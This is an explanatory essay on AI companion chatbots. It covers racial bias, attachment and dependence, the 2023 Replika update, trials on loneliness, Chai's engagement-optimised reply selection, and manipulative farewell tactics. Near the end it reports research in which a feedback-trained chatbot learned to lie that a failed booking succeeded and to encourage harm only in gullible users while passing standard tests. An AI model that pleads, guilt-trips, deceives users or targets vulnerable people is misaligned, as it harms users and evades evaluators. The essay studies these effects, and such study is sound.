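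An AI companion that behaves the same whatever its assigned race avoids caricature, but it usually sounds like a middle-class White American and cannot offer the familiarity that some users want. If its behavior varies by race, its portrayal of a Black or Asian person draws on training text that contains many stereotypes. User satisfaction isn't enough to show which design is better, because a user can be pleased by a stereotype that demeans other people.

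### Remedies, and whether bias is only hidden

Post-training reduces some bias. Eloundou and colleagues compared four models before and after reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards preferred replies, on tasks chosen because they showed bias. The finished models showed roughly 3 to 12 times less gender stereotyping. Before this stage, GPT-4o mini answered the prompt "What is 44:4" with a ratio of adults to infants for a user named Melissa and with something about chromosomes and genetic algorithms for one named Anthony. Afterwards, it told both that 44 divided by 4 is 11.

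Critics object that such training teaches a model to avoid offensive remarks about named groups without removing the underlying prejudice. The dialect results of Hofmann and colleagues are the best evidence for this. Bai and colleagues also found that models that did well on standard bias tests still made stereotyped associations in indirect ones. *Stereotypically Yours*, a newer paper, hints at the same problem. GPT-5-nano showed few racial differences in its aggression ratings, but it rated low-income characters 13 points more aggressive than middle-income ones and women 12 points less aggressive than men. The model's developers may have addressed race but overlooked class and sex.

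The objection goes too far if it means that training only hides bias, because stereotyping by first name, which is also an indirect cue, fell sharply. More likely, training reduces the biases that developers test for and does less about cues they have not thought of. Broader testing is therefore worthwhile, but a good score on a familiar test is weak evidence of how a model will respond to an unfamiliar cue.

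Instructions meant to reduce bias have had mixed results. Neplenbroek and colleagues told models not to base advice on any characteristic of the user, but this helped only with political questions. Goel and colleagues had more success with a detailed protocol, written with a clinician, that told models how to acknowledge what a person discloses, assess immediate safety and guide the person to support. Replies that blamed identity fell to 0.3% in one set of posts and 0.8% in the other, and crisis resources appeared in at least 93% of replies. The protocol probably worked better because it gave the models specific steps to follow, though the two studies differ too much to prove this. However, it also made the models engage less with identity in general, including where a user might have wanted them to.

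ChatGPT users can easily remove the name cue by deleting stored memories or switching the memory feature off, but removing dialect or topic is impractical because they are part of the request. Forcing every answer to be the same would remove useful tailoring along with the bias, and Abeliuk and colleagues concede that current methods can't distinguish the two. Training on more dialect text and using raters who speak those dialects would directly address two of the causes, but the studies described here tested neither remedy.

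A chatbot could often ask users about themselves instead of guessing. Goel and colleagues suggest that a model should invite clarification before it connects someone's identity with their distress, and one of the companion users wanted the app to ask about preferences. A question takes the user a few seconds to answer, but a wrong guess about why someone is in despair could end the conversation.

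## Emotional attachment and dependence

People confided in chatbots long before large language models existed. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum released at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1966, had no knowledge of the world or of the person typing, but some users still told it things they didn't want anyone else to read.

### How ELIZA worked

In its best-known version ELIZA played a psychotherapist. The program had a list of keywords, each with patterns to match and templates for a reply. Suppose a user types, "My boss never listens to me." The program swaps the pronouns, turning "my" into "your" and "me" into "you", and applies a rule attached to the keyword:

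[anything] your [rest] → Why do you say your [rest]?

If a user types "My boss never listens to me", ELIZA replies, "Why do you say your boss never listens to you?" If the user then types "It's hopeless", the program finds no keyword and uses a stock phrase such as "Please go on". It can also reuse a sentence it stored earlier and reply, "Earlier you said your boss never listens to you." This reply seems attentive, but all its specific details came from the user.

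Weizenbaum gave ELIZA the role of a therapist because a therapist can ask about almost anything without seeming ignorant. If a patient mentions a boat trip and the therapist says, "Tell me about boats," the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. Users made the same assumption about ELIZA. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room.

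As her request suggests, the ELIZA effect, in which people credit a program with understanding or feelings, can affect even those who know they are typing to a machine. People may also confide in a program because it seems less likely than a person to judge them. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, cite research suggesting that people feel less exposed when they disclose something to a computer. They add that this feeling of safety is no indication of who can read the text. ELIZA's users had little reason to fear that others would read what they typed, but a companion app may keep everything a user tells it.

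### What current chatbots add

ELIZA could only rearrange what a user had typed, but a current companion app can write a fitting reply to nearly anything. It can also remember a user's job interview and ask about it a week later without prompting. These apps are available at any hour for little or no money, and *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) notes that users need not worry about annoying them by coming back too often.

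For *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) built a companion chatbot called Day and had 22 adults talk to it for a month. One participant said it had "a mind of its own". The impression grew stronger when Day kept asking for more detail about a participant's feelings, which made some people feel pushed. Afterwards the researchers showed participants the hidden instructions behind the conversations. Some then felt more in control, and others were disenchanted.

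Companion chatbots also profess feelings. The Eliza chatbot that Pierre used told him it would stay with him forever, a statement the original ELIZA program had no rule for producing. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) argues that such lines affect people in two ways. A user may seek comfort from the chatbot and also feel responsible for comforting it, so leaving means both losing support and abandoning something that seems to need them. He also argues that companion apps lack the drawbacks of other things people get attached to, since celebrities don't answer, pets can't discuss a bad day, and friends are sometimes asleep or critical. This comparison is his own classification, not a measurement, and it leaves out what friends can do that an app can't, such as introduce someone to other friends.

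### Attachment, reliance and dependence

Attachment is an emotional bond. Psychologists recognise it by four signs: wanting to stay close, distress at separation, turning to the other for comfort, and drawing enough security from the bond to get on with the rest of life. De Freitas finds all four among companion users, though he calls the evidence for the last tentative. Reliance describes behaviour. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the extent to which a person turns to an AI for emotional support and for managing their feelings. Neither attachment nor reliance is a problem in itself.

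Dependence is reliance that the user cannot easily reduce and that displaces other support. Nguyen and colleagues use the term "overreliance" for much the same thing and look for use that becomes compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's autonomy. One can ask whether the user has tried and failed to cut down, whether they are giving up friends, sleep or work for the chatbot, and whether they let it settle questions they used to settle themselves. Reliance has become harmful if it also leaves the person worse off. Hours of use are a poor guide, since a housebound person may spend three hours a day with an app and be no worse off.

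A hypothetical 71-year-old widower talks to a companion app for half an hour every evening. He feels less lonely, sleeps better and still plays cards on Thursdays. He relies on the app and may well be attached to it, but when it goes down for a week, he grumbles and rings his daughter. He shows none of the signs of dependence. He should still be asked again in six months, because someone who feels better may put off the harder work of meeting people.

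A student who stops answering her friends, drops football, and twice deletes the app and reinstalls it the same night meets the criteria. But it matters when she stopped answering. If she withdrew months before she downloaded the app, she may be using it to replace company she had already lost for another reason, and removing it would not restore her friendships.

A third user grieves because an update has changed her AI companion's personality. Her grief is evidence of attachment, but people also grieve for dogs without being called dependent. If she is back at work on Monday and talks about it with her sister, she was not dependent on the app. She has still been hurt, by a company's decision rather than her own habits.

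Nguyen and colleagues looked for signs of overreliance and harm in 114 transcripts donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. They left out pure role-play, and several people coded each transcript. At least one behaviour linked to overreliance appeared in 63.2% of the transcripts, and evidence of harm in 10.5%. The most common of these behaviours was treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, which could be as mild as asking it for a story about its "life as a spy". The behaviours closest to dependence were rare. In five transcripts, users said they had no need to talk to others, and in one, a user returned to the app compulsively.

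The behaviours were also very unevenly spread, with five transcripts containing 61% of the messages the coders flagged. The harm figure is less reliable than it looks because the list of harms includes "dependency" and "attachment", so it partly counts the same thing twice. Transcripts also cannot show harms such as a missed football practice unless the user mentions them.

### The 2023 Replika change

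On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content on the app. The company responded by removing erotic role-play, which it had sold as part of a subscription, for users everywhere and without warning. Companions that had flirted with users the day before now answered "let's change the subject". Users described feeling rejected and heartbroken, and moderators of the Reddit forum posted links to suicide prevention lines. On 24 March the company let people who had joined before February return to the earlier version.

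*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) used software to classify the tone of 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the update to 141 a day after it. That sixfold increase exaggerates the shift in mood, because people were posting more overall, and positive posts also rose, from 24 a day to 60. The share of negative posts, a better measure, rose by 11 percentage points, whereas it had fallen by one over the same weeks of 2022.

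Replika users were probably both mourning a partner and complaining about a feature they had paid for. Users who had never paid for erotic role-play also reported that their companion's personality had changed, which is hard to explain as a dispute over a subscription. A separate survey by De Freitas and colleagues also suggests a mix of the two reactions. It asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing various things for good and to rate their reactions out of 100. Expected disappointment was 75 for both Replika and a favourite app. Expected mourning was 64 for Replika, compared with 47 for a favourite brand and 75 for a pet.

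In another survey, researchers recruited 101 users from Reddit forums devoted to Replika. These users rated their Replika as closer than a close friend, though not as close as a family member. They felt no closer to their colleagues than to the brands they bought, and the researchers suspect they were more reclusive than most people. The surveys describe devoted users well, but we can't use them to estimate how many of Replika's millions of customers grieved in February 2023.

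Later closures and updates have had similar effects. When the companion app Soulmate shut down in 2023, a user called Mike lost Anne, the character he had created. "I hope she can come back," he told a researcher, according to Scientific American. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and thousands of users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o until the company made it available again. A researcher who read 1,482 of their posts found people grieving as they would for a dead friend, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"*. De Freitas says the Replika change produced more sadness and more language suggesting poor mental health than OpenAI's did, which makes sense if fewer ChatGPT users thought of the chatbot as a partner.

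Unlike most human relationships, a relationship with an AI companion can end suddenly because a company changes the product. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) hypothesizes that exposure to product shutdowns and the lack of a natural endpoint to the relationship are among the features most likely to hurt users. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) found no platform that had planned how such relationships should end, although new rules to protect vulnerable users are likely to make endings more common.

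### How many people use companions, and why

The largest user numbers come from companies and are the least informative. More than half a billion people have downloaded products such as Replika and Xiaoice, a Chinese companion chatbot, but many of them will have tried one only once. Replika has had over 40 million users in total, while De Freitas puts active users at 2.5 million for Replika, 28 million for Character.AI and 4 million for Chai. The same three figures appear in the 2024 paper on Replika, so they are at least two years old.

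Nguyen and colleagues cite recent American surveys in which 4% of adults used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. Among teenagers, 16% used them for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice.

A better-known figure for teenagers is much higher, at 72%. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that studies children and technology, surveyed 1,060 people aged 13 to 17 in spring 2025 and found that this share had used an AI companion at least once. About half used one at least a few times a month, and 13% did so daily. A third had chosen an AI companion over a person for a serious conversation. The 72% is higher than the 16% mostly because it includes anyone who had tried a companion once, while the 16% covers only use for a particular purpose. The figure for emotional support was 12% in both surveys.

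Bengio and colleagues reproduce a survey of 404 regular users in which the most common reasons for continuing were enjoyment and curiosity about the technology, followed by passing the time, reducing stress and seeking company. However, people may be reluctant to say in a survey that they are lonely, and someone who starts out of curiosity can stay for other reasons.

### Evidence that companions help

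De Freitas reports experiments he ran with colleagues in which talking to an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than writing a journal, watching YouTube or using a chatbot built for tasks. The main reason seemed to be that people felt heard. Over a week, each day's conversation brought relief, but participants did not become steadily less lonely.

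A longer trial assigned some college students a companion app designed to support well-being. After six weeks, they reported better well-being, less loneliness and a stronger sense of connection to their university than students without the app. Because the comparison group got nothing, part of the gain may have come simply from being given something meant to help.

In another experiment, people texted every day with either a supportive chatbot or a randomly chosen human peer, and texting a peer reduced loneliness more. De Freitas reasonably objects that the human pairs had met briefly beforehand and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. The result still suggests that an ordinary, untrained stranger can relieve loneliness better than a very attentive chatbot. However, a lonely person often has no one else to talk to late at night.

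In one study, 3% of Replika users said the app had helped keep them from suicide. Nobody can check what would have happened without it, and the study relied on people who were still using the app. But many reports of harm have the same limitations, and it would be inconsistent to believe users only when they say a chatbot made things worse.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment, run jointly by MIT and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a warmer "engaging" voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

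Over the month, participants' loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly. Neither change can be attributed to ChatGPT, because the trial had no comparison group without a chatbot. The researchers acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

The table gives the main results as regression coefficients, all adjusted for the person's starting score. The first column of results shows how much the final score differed for each extra unit of daily use, and the others show the average difference between two groups. A dash means the researchers reported no significant difference.

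| Outcome (scale) | More daily use | Neutral voice compared with text | Engaging voice compared with text | Personal topics compared with free choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | +0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Time with other people (0–5) | −0.05 | – | – | – |
| Emotional dependence (1–5) | +0.10 | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.06 |
| Problematic use (1–5) | +0.04 | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 |

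The differences between groups are tiny. A person would not notice a gap of 0.04 on a four-point scale. Voice was associated with less dependence than text, though a human-sounding voice might be expected to create more. People who typed also disclosed more about themselves. Fang and colleagues suggest that typing feels more private and lets users imagine whatever voice they like. The advantage of voice shrank among people who talked for longer.

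News coverage of the trial focused on the first column, where heavier users ended up lonelier and more dependent. But this is the only part of the table that the experiment did not randomise, because participants chose how long to talk. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and one person reached nearly 28. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) sets out the research questions that the team registered in advance, which were about voice and topic.

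Dependence in this trial means distress at separation from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it, a narrower definition than the one above. The average score was only 1.45 out of 5 after the first week. Most participants had never used a companion app, and those who had scored higher on dependence at the end. People who seek out a Replika partner may not react in the same way as people paid to chat with ChatGPT for five minutes.

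### Replika against word games

A smaller trial had a comparison group, which the MIT study lacked. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. The researchers checked time-stamped screenshots to confirm participation, and 155 finished.

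The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (measured by a questionnaire about friendships, support and belonging) or in how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. People who were more psychologically vulnerable at the start reported no greater impact than the rest. Four weeks after the trial, 22% of the Replika group said they had kept using the app, while 62% of the word-game group said they had kept playing.

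The trial is good evidence that a companion app does not hook everyone who tries it. It is weaker evidence about the people most at risk, because the participants had not sought a companion. With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only a difference of nearly half a standard deviation, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm. Wordle is also a high standard of comparison, since millions of people play it daily without being paid.

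The Replika group did express a stronger wish for contact after one and two weeks, averaging about 1.9 on a five-point scale compared with about 1.5 for the other group, but the gap had disappeared by day 21. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a desire to connect with other people. The questions covered only whether participants wanted company, support or someone to talk to at that moment. The answers do not show whether the chats had made people more sociable or had left them wanting something more.

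People who saw Replika as more humanlike also thought it had helped their relationships more, a strong correlation (0.71 by the last day). This link did not appear in the social health questionnaire. Perhaps people who warm to a chatbot tend to think well of its effects, regardless of what they actually are.

Guingrich and Graziano also review earlier studies that followed people over time, which had mixed results. In a 2021 study, 118 people talked to Mitsuku, an older chatbot, seven times over three weeks and liked it less as they went on, perhaps because it was much more limited than today's companions. In interviews over 12 weeks, 28 new Replika users described relationships that deepened gradually, much as human ones do. In a five-week experiment with 149 people, those encouraged to talk to a chatbot about their feelings became more attached to it but not more dependent on it.

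### Why heavy use and loneliness go together

Many studies find that heavy users are lonelier, but even a chatbot that reduces loneliness could produce this result if lonely people use it more. Suppose an app lowers everyone's loneliness by 0.2 points on a four-point scale, taking heavy users from 3.0 to 2.8 and light users from 2.0 to 1.8. A survey taken afterwards would find the heavy users a full point lonelier, although the app had helped all of them.

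Measuring loneliness at the start, as Fang and colleagues did, removes much, but not all, of this problem. If a participant's partner moves out in the second week, she will probably talk to the chatbot more and end the month lonelier than she began it. The breakup caused both changes, but in the data the chatting would appear to have made her lonelier. Bengio and colleagues cite studies suggesting that existing vulnerabilities tend to drive heavier use.

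None of this shows that chatbots are harmless. Using one leaves less time for other people, and a companion that always agrees may make friendships seem like hard work. Loneliness could also lead people to use chatbots, which could then make them lonelier. Favourable findings are open to the same doubts, because people harmed by an app may delete it and so be missing from surveys of its regular users.

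Longer studies would help, but only if they include a comparison group without AI. De Freitas mentions a 12-month panel study that raised concerns about chatbots replacing human contact but lacked such a group. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes research, presented in 2026, that combined social media data with users' own accounts. Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, stressed that the effects depend heavily on context and said, "we don't yet know what these systems are doing to us."

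A better test would randomise the amount of use among people who already have a companion app, for example by asking half of them to stop for a month. It would have to last long enough for any distress at the separation to fade, since researchers might otherwise mistake the effects of withdrawal for evidence that the app helps. They would also need to consider carefully whether it is right to ask this of people whose main source of comfort is the app.

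### Teenagers

AI companions may both help and harm teenagers more than adults, since teenagers are still learning how to argue with friends and make up. Namvarpour and colleagues studied 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had judged likely to come from 13- to 17-year-olds, using clues such as a stated age or a mention of teachers and exams. The posters described using companions for comfort, to explore who they were and to rehearse difficult conversations. They also described attachments they found hard to break, friendships they had let go and trouble with schoolwork. They felt guilt or grief even when they knew the companion was artificial.

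Like the Replika screenshots that Zhang and colleagues collected, these posts cannot show how common any of this is. The team studying the posts searched specifically for attachment, distress and overuse, then told a model to prioritise passages about dependence and difficulty stopping. Nobody verified the ages, although the model's judgements agreed with the researchers' labels about 91% of the time in a test on 1,000 posts.

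The posts are better evidence of how dependence develops than of how often it does. Several features that teenagers valued also made the chatbots hard to leave. A companion that remembers a user's secrets can be comforting because it does so, but deleting it means losing the only other record of those secrets. Both trials described above enrolled adults, so they do not show whether a 15-year-old who rehearses an awkward conversation with a chatbot becomes more or less likely to have it with a friend.

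## Emotional manipulation and training for engagement

A chatbot that remembers a user's secrets can be hard to leave even if nobody designed it to be. But some companion apps also respond to a goodbye by pleading with users to stay or reproaching them for leaving, and Chai, the company whose app hosted Eliza, chose its chatbots' replies by how likely they were to keep people talking. Whether either practice counts as manipulation depends partly on how the term is defined.

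### What counts as manipulation

Many scholars define manipulation as hidden influence. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) quotes a definition by Susser and colleagues, in which a manipulator intentionally and covertly steers someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how they decide. A shop assistant who praises a mattress is persuading the customer. If the assistant notices that the customer has been crying and keeps mentioning sleepless nights, that is manipulation, because the customer doesn't know why the subject keeps coming up.

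Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) point out in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* that this definition doesn't account well for guilt trips. A mother who says "Go, then, I'll eat alone" hides nothing, and her son knows exactly what she wants, but most people would still call the remark manipulative.

Under other definitions, influence doesn't have to be hidden to count as manipulation; it only has to exploit a weakness. A guilt trip then qualifies, because it exploits a person's reluctance to hurt others. A photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet might qualify too, since it frightens smokers without telling them anything new. Most people accept the photograph, perhaps because smokers have good reason to fear lung disease. By that reasoning, an app that says it will be lonely is harder to justify, because nobody has shown that its loneliness is real.

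Carroll and colleagues break the concept into four tests.

| Test | Question | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Did influencing people raise the system's reward in training? | A system may not act on an incentive, or may copy manipulative text without having one |
| Intent | Does the system in some sense plan how its behaviour will affect a goal? | Researchers have no agreed way to measure this |
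| Covertness | Is the person unaware of how the system is trying to influence them? | People may know they are talking to an AI but not how it picks its replies |
| Harm | Would the person have been better off without the influence? | Nobody observes the alternative, and people disagree about which changes are harmful |

Definitions differ in which of these they require. A definition that requires harm, for example, would exclude registering people as organ donors unless they opt out. This policy works largely through inertia, and some people regard it as manipulation for a good cause.

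Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. In their view, influence that a person knows about is persuasion if the person accepts it and coercion if not. The guilt trip fits neither description well. On the account they cite, coercion means leaving someone only one acceptable option, and the son can still go out.

### How Chai selected its replies

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes Chai's method. The paper appeared in March 2023, the same month as Pierre's story, and Chai's founders, Rialan and Beauchamp, co-wrote it.

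The chatbot was a version of GPT-J with further training on novels and other literature. Training on ordinary conversations had made the replies bland. For each message from a user, GPT-J wrote several candidate replies, usually four. A much smaller reward model then read the recent conversation and gave each candidate a score:

score = P(the user keeps talking | this reply, the conversation so far)

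The app sent the candidate reply that the reward model scored highest. This changed which of GPT-J's replies people saw, but did not change GPT-J.

Chai trained its reward model mostly on people's behaviour instead of asking them what they found engaging. The training data came from 50 million partial conversations. Chai's main method labelled the last replies before a user left as unengaging and all earlier replies as engaging. Labelling the last two replies as unengaging worked better than labelling only the final one, and labelling more than two did not help.

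This rule can penalise a reply that helps someone log off. Irvine and colleagues do not discuss such a case, so the following example is inferred from the rule, and its replies and scores are invented. A user writes at one in the morning that she has work tomorrow but can't stop thinking.

| Candidate reply | Score |
|---|---|
| "Write down what's worrying you, put the phone away and try to sleep." | 0.35 |
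| "That sounds tiring. Do you often sleep badly?" | 0.71 |
| "What are you thinking about?" | 0.78 |
| "Stay with me a bit longer. I hate it when you go." | 0.82 |

The app sends the plea to stay. The advice to sleep scores lowest because people who received similar advice in the past often took it and ended the conversation, so the advice entered the training data as a failure. It counts as a failure even if the user replies "Thanks, good night", because the better-performing version of the rule requires two messages after the advice. The rule treats a user who left because she felt better the same as one who left because she was bored.

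The plea would not necessarily score highest in practice. If enough users found it off-putting and left, the reward model would learn to give it a lower score, because the rule favours whatever has kept people talking.

Chai tested the method on groups of 10,000 new users and found that it lengthened the average conversation by up to 70% and raised retention, the share of new users still active after a month, by more than 30%. These are relative increases, so if 10 in 100 users would have stayed without the reward model, about 13 would have stayed with it.

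Conversation length and user retention turned out to be rather different measures. In a 30-day test, Chai compared three reward models with using no reward model. One used the app's button for requesting a different reply, on the assumption that people press it when they dislike the one they got.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention after 30 days |
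|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The model that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. Most of the gain in retention came from avoiding replies that users rejected. Also predicting whether users would continue added so little that the difference could be due to chance. The sleepless user who takes good advice and goes to bed ends the conversation, but has not rejected the reply by asking for a different one. Chai could apparently have kept most of its extra customers without penalising replies after which people stop chatting.

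None of these labels refers to emotion, although Rialan told Vice that Chai had also optimised for it. If the chatbots became more emotional, it may have been because emotional replies kept people talking, or because the model had picked up the tone from novels. Chai Research's web page *AI Post Training* mentions only "optimizing for user retention" and real-world engagement.

Nothing published shows which version Pierre used. In its tests, Chai used a reward model to choose replies for some users but not for others. Accounts of Chai's training with human feedback also differ. The Vice text as it appears on Zeus News describes it as reinforcement learning, which normally changes the language model itself, whereas Irvine and colleagues treat reinforcement learning as a later step. There have since been many more versions, with more than 100 new language models a week according to Latent Space's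 *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chat + AI with >1.4m DAU*, an interview with Beauchamp.

### Can a chatbot manipulate without intentions?

Eliza told Pierre it felt that he loved it more than he loved his wife, and promised to stay with him forever. Most people would call this manipulative if a person had written it to a frightened married man. A defender of the app could argue that Eliza manipulated nobody, because manipulation requires an intention to influence someone and a chatbot has no intentions.

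Manipulation may not require a deliberate plan. Carroll and colleagues cite Baron, who argues that a manipulator needs only an aim and recklessness about how to achieve it. For example, a man who sulks whenever his girlfriend goes out may keep her at home without ever having decided to control her. But he does want something, so even Baron's weaker requirement excludes a chatbot that wants nothing.

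One could define manipulation by its effects alone, regardless of intention. Research on dark patterns, interface designs that benefit a company at the user's expense, often does this. But accidents then count as manipulation. A system that tries replies at random will occasionally produce a manipulative one, and it seems odd to class that with a reply the system produces reliably because it works.

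Whether a chatbot has intentions depends on how intention is defined. Few people would say that GPT-J has conscious wishes, but Carroll and colleagues use a weaker definition that requires only something like planning towards a goal. They cite Ashton's conditions: the system has alternatives, can detect the result, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it.

Chai's selection software comes close to meeting these conditions. The company's logs recorded which users stayed, and a reward model predicted whether a user would stay after each of four candidate replies. The software sent the reply with the best prediction. It falls short on foresight, because the reward model had learned which replies tend to precede further messages, not what causes people to write them. The model also predicted only a message or two ahead, and a plan to come between Pierre and his wife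 would have required looking much further.

Describing the software as if it had a goal may still be the easiest way to predict its replies. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this strategy the "intentional stance", a concept Freire and colleagues discuss. But being predictable in this way does not make a program blameworthy.

Even if only the people at Chai had aims, someone could still have manipulated Pierre. A casino wants to win even though the slot machines it installs want nothing. Similarly, a company that selects replies because they keep people talking is using software to influence its customers, even if no employee reads the replies.

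*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists several possible sources of the missing intention, including the designers' aims, the product's purpose, the user's intention and the foreseeable effects. Much as in negligence, foreseeability depends on what a careful company should have expected. Chai could have expected that rewarding long conversations would sometimes favour clinging replies, though it could hardly have predicted this particular exchange. If a user wrote the settings for Pierre's Eliza and made the character jealous, that user would be partly responsible.

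The four tests give a mixed result for Eliza's jealous lines. If Pierre's version used the reward model, the software had an incentive to produce them, since a declaration of jealousy invites an answer. But GPT-J could have imitated the many jealous lovers in novels without any incentive. Pierre could read the declaration but presumably did not know how the app chose it, so the influence was partly hidden. Its contribution to his death is unknown. It is reasonable to call the lines manipulative, because they put pressure on a vulnerable man's affections by professing a feeling that probably did not exist, but the evidence does not show that they were a deliberate tactic.

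### Pleas at the moment of leaving

People often say goodbye to a chatbot instead of just closing the app. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found a farewell in 11.5% of conversations on Flourish, a companion app for mental well-being, and in 23.2% on Cleverbot, an older chatbot. In the longest conversations, the share exceeded half. A farewell signals that the user is about to leave while the app can still respond.

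To test how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye, the researchers had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with a chatbot and then said it was leaving. They did this 200 times on each of six popular apps, and two of the researchers judged the replies. Manipulative replies made up 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI, 13.5% on Chai and none on Flourish. The paper's main figure of 37% is an average that excludes Flourish. The share across all 1,200 farewells is 31%.

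The researchers then tested five of the six tactics they had found. In one experiment, 1,161 adults talked for 15 minutes to a companion called Jessie and sent a farewell. Jessie replied with either a neutral goodbye or a manipulative message, and participants could then keep talking for up to ten more minutes. In another, 1,137 adults read a short exchange with a similar reply and rated how much they wanted to stop using such an app. The table combines these results with those of the audit.

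| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Further messages per person | Wish to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 0.23 | 46 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
| Claiming to need the user | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |
| Pressing for an answer | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
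| Hinting at something unsaid | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraint | The character grabs the user's arm | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |
| Ignoring the farewell | The chatbot carries on as before | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

(The audit shares add up to more than 100%, evidently because some replies used more than one tactic. The neutral message in the rating experiment was "Okay. That's all for now".)

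All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer than a neutral goodbye did. Hinting at something unsaid was the most effective, adding about 82 seconds. The paper's headline figure, a fourteenfold increase in messages, sounds more dramatic because almost nobody continued after a neutral goodbye. Losing a minute or so in an evening is minor, but *Manipulation and the AI Act* argues that such losses can add up to years.

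The experiment probably overstates how well the tactics work on someone who really wants to leave. Participants said goodbye because the researchers had told them that the required time was over and that they should now send a farewell, not because they had somewhere else to be. A chatbot that says it has one more thing to tell the user also invites a reply, while "Goodbye and take care" does not. Any unfinished remark, even a harmless one, might have had some of the same effect.

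The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people wrote back after a manipulative reply. About three quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% answered politely, some reassuring the chatbot. Statistically, curiosity and anger explained the additional messages, but guilt did not. The guilt result gives little support to De Freitas's theory that companions keep people talking by making them feel responsible, though 15 minutes may have been too short for people to start caring about the chatbot, Jessie.

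Users' displeasure is unlikely to put an end to the most effective tactic, hinting at something unsaid. Unlike needy or restraining messages, these hints did not make people want to quit the app, even though people rated them as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company that tracked only cancellations would have no reason to remove them.

Chai's comparatively low rate is surprising, given its history of selecting replies for engagement. The company may have changed its methods by 2025, or a reward model trained on real users' behaviour may have learned that clingy replies drive people away. A high rate also does not prove that a company planned the pleas. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random. These apps have millions of characters, many written by users, and some pleas may have come from characters written to be possessive, such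 as a jealous boyfriend.

### Learning whom to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a chatbot can learn to manipulate people without anyone asking it to. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave Llama's replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Training then made the approved kinds of reply more likely, and the cycle repeated.

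In one task, the chatbot tried to book a ticket with a tool that failed, and the user could not see the failure. Because users reacted badly when told of an error, the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In conversations modelled on therapy, it learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence in users who wanted that encouragement.

Most people would not reward a therapist for that, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users open to such exploitation. The background information implied that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and to give everyone else appropriate advice. The effect also appeared when the background information differed in ways other than gullibility.

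The chatbot got the highest ratings by encouraging the 2% and advising the 98% well, because using either approach with everybody would have lost one group's approval.

Such behaviour is easy to miss. If 2% of conversations involve an exploitable user, a tester who reads 50 at random has about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing none of them. The model trained with 2% exploitable users scored the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language.

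The remedies Williams and colleagues tried only partly worked. Mixing in safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved scores on the standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more, though not reliably. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about its failures but began to talk people out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

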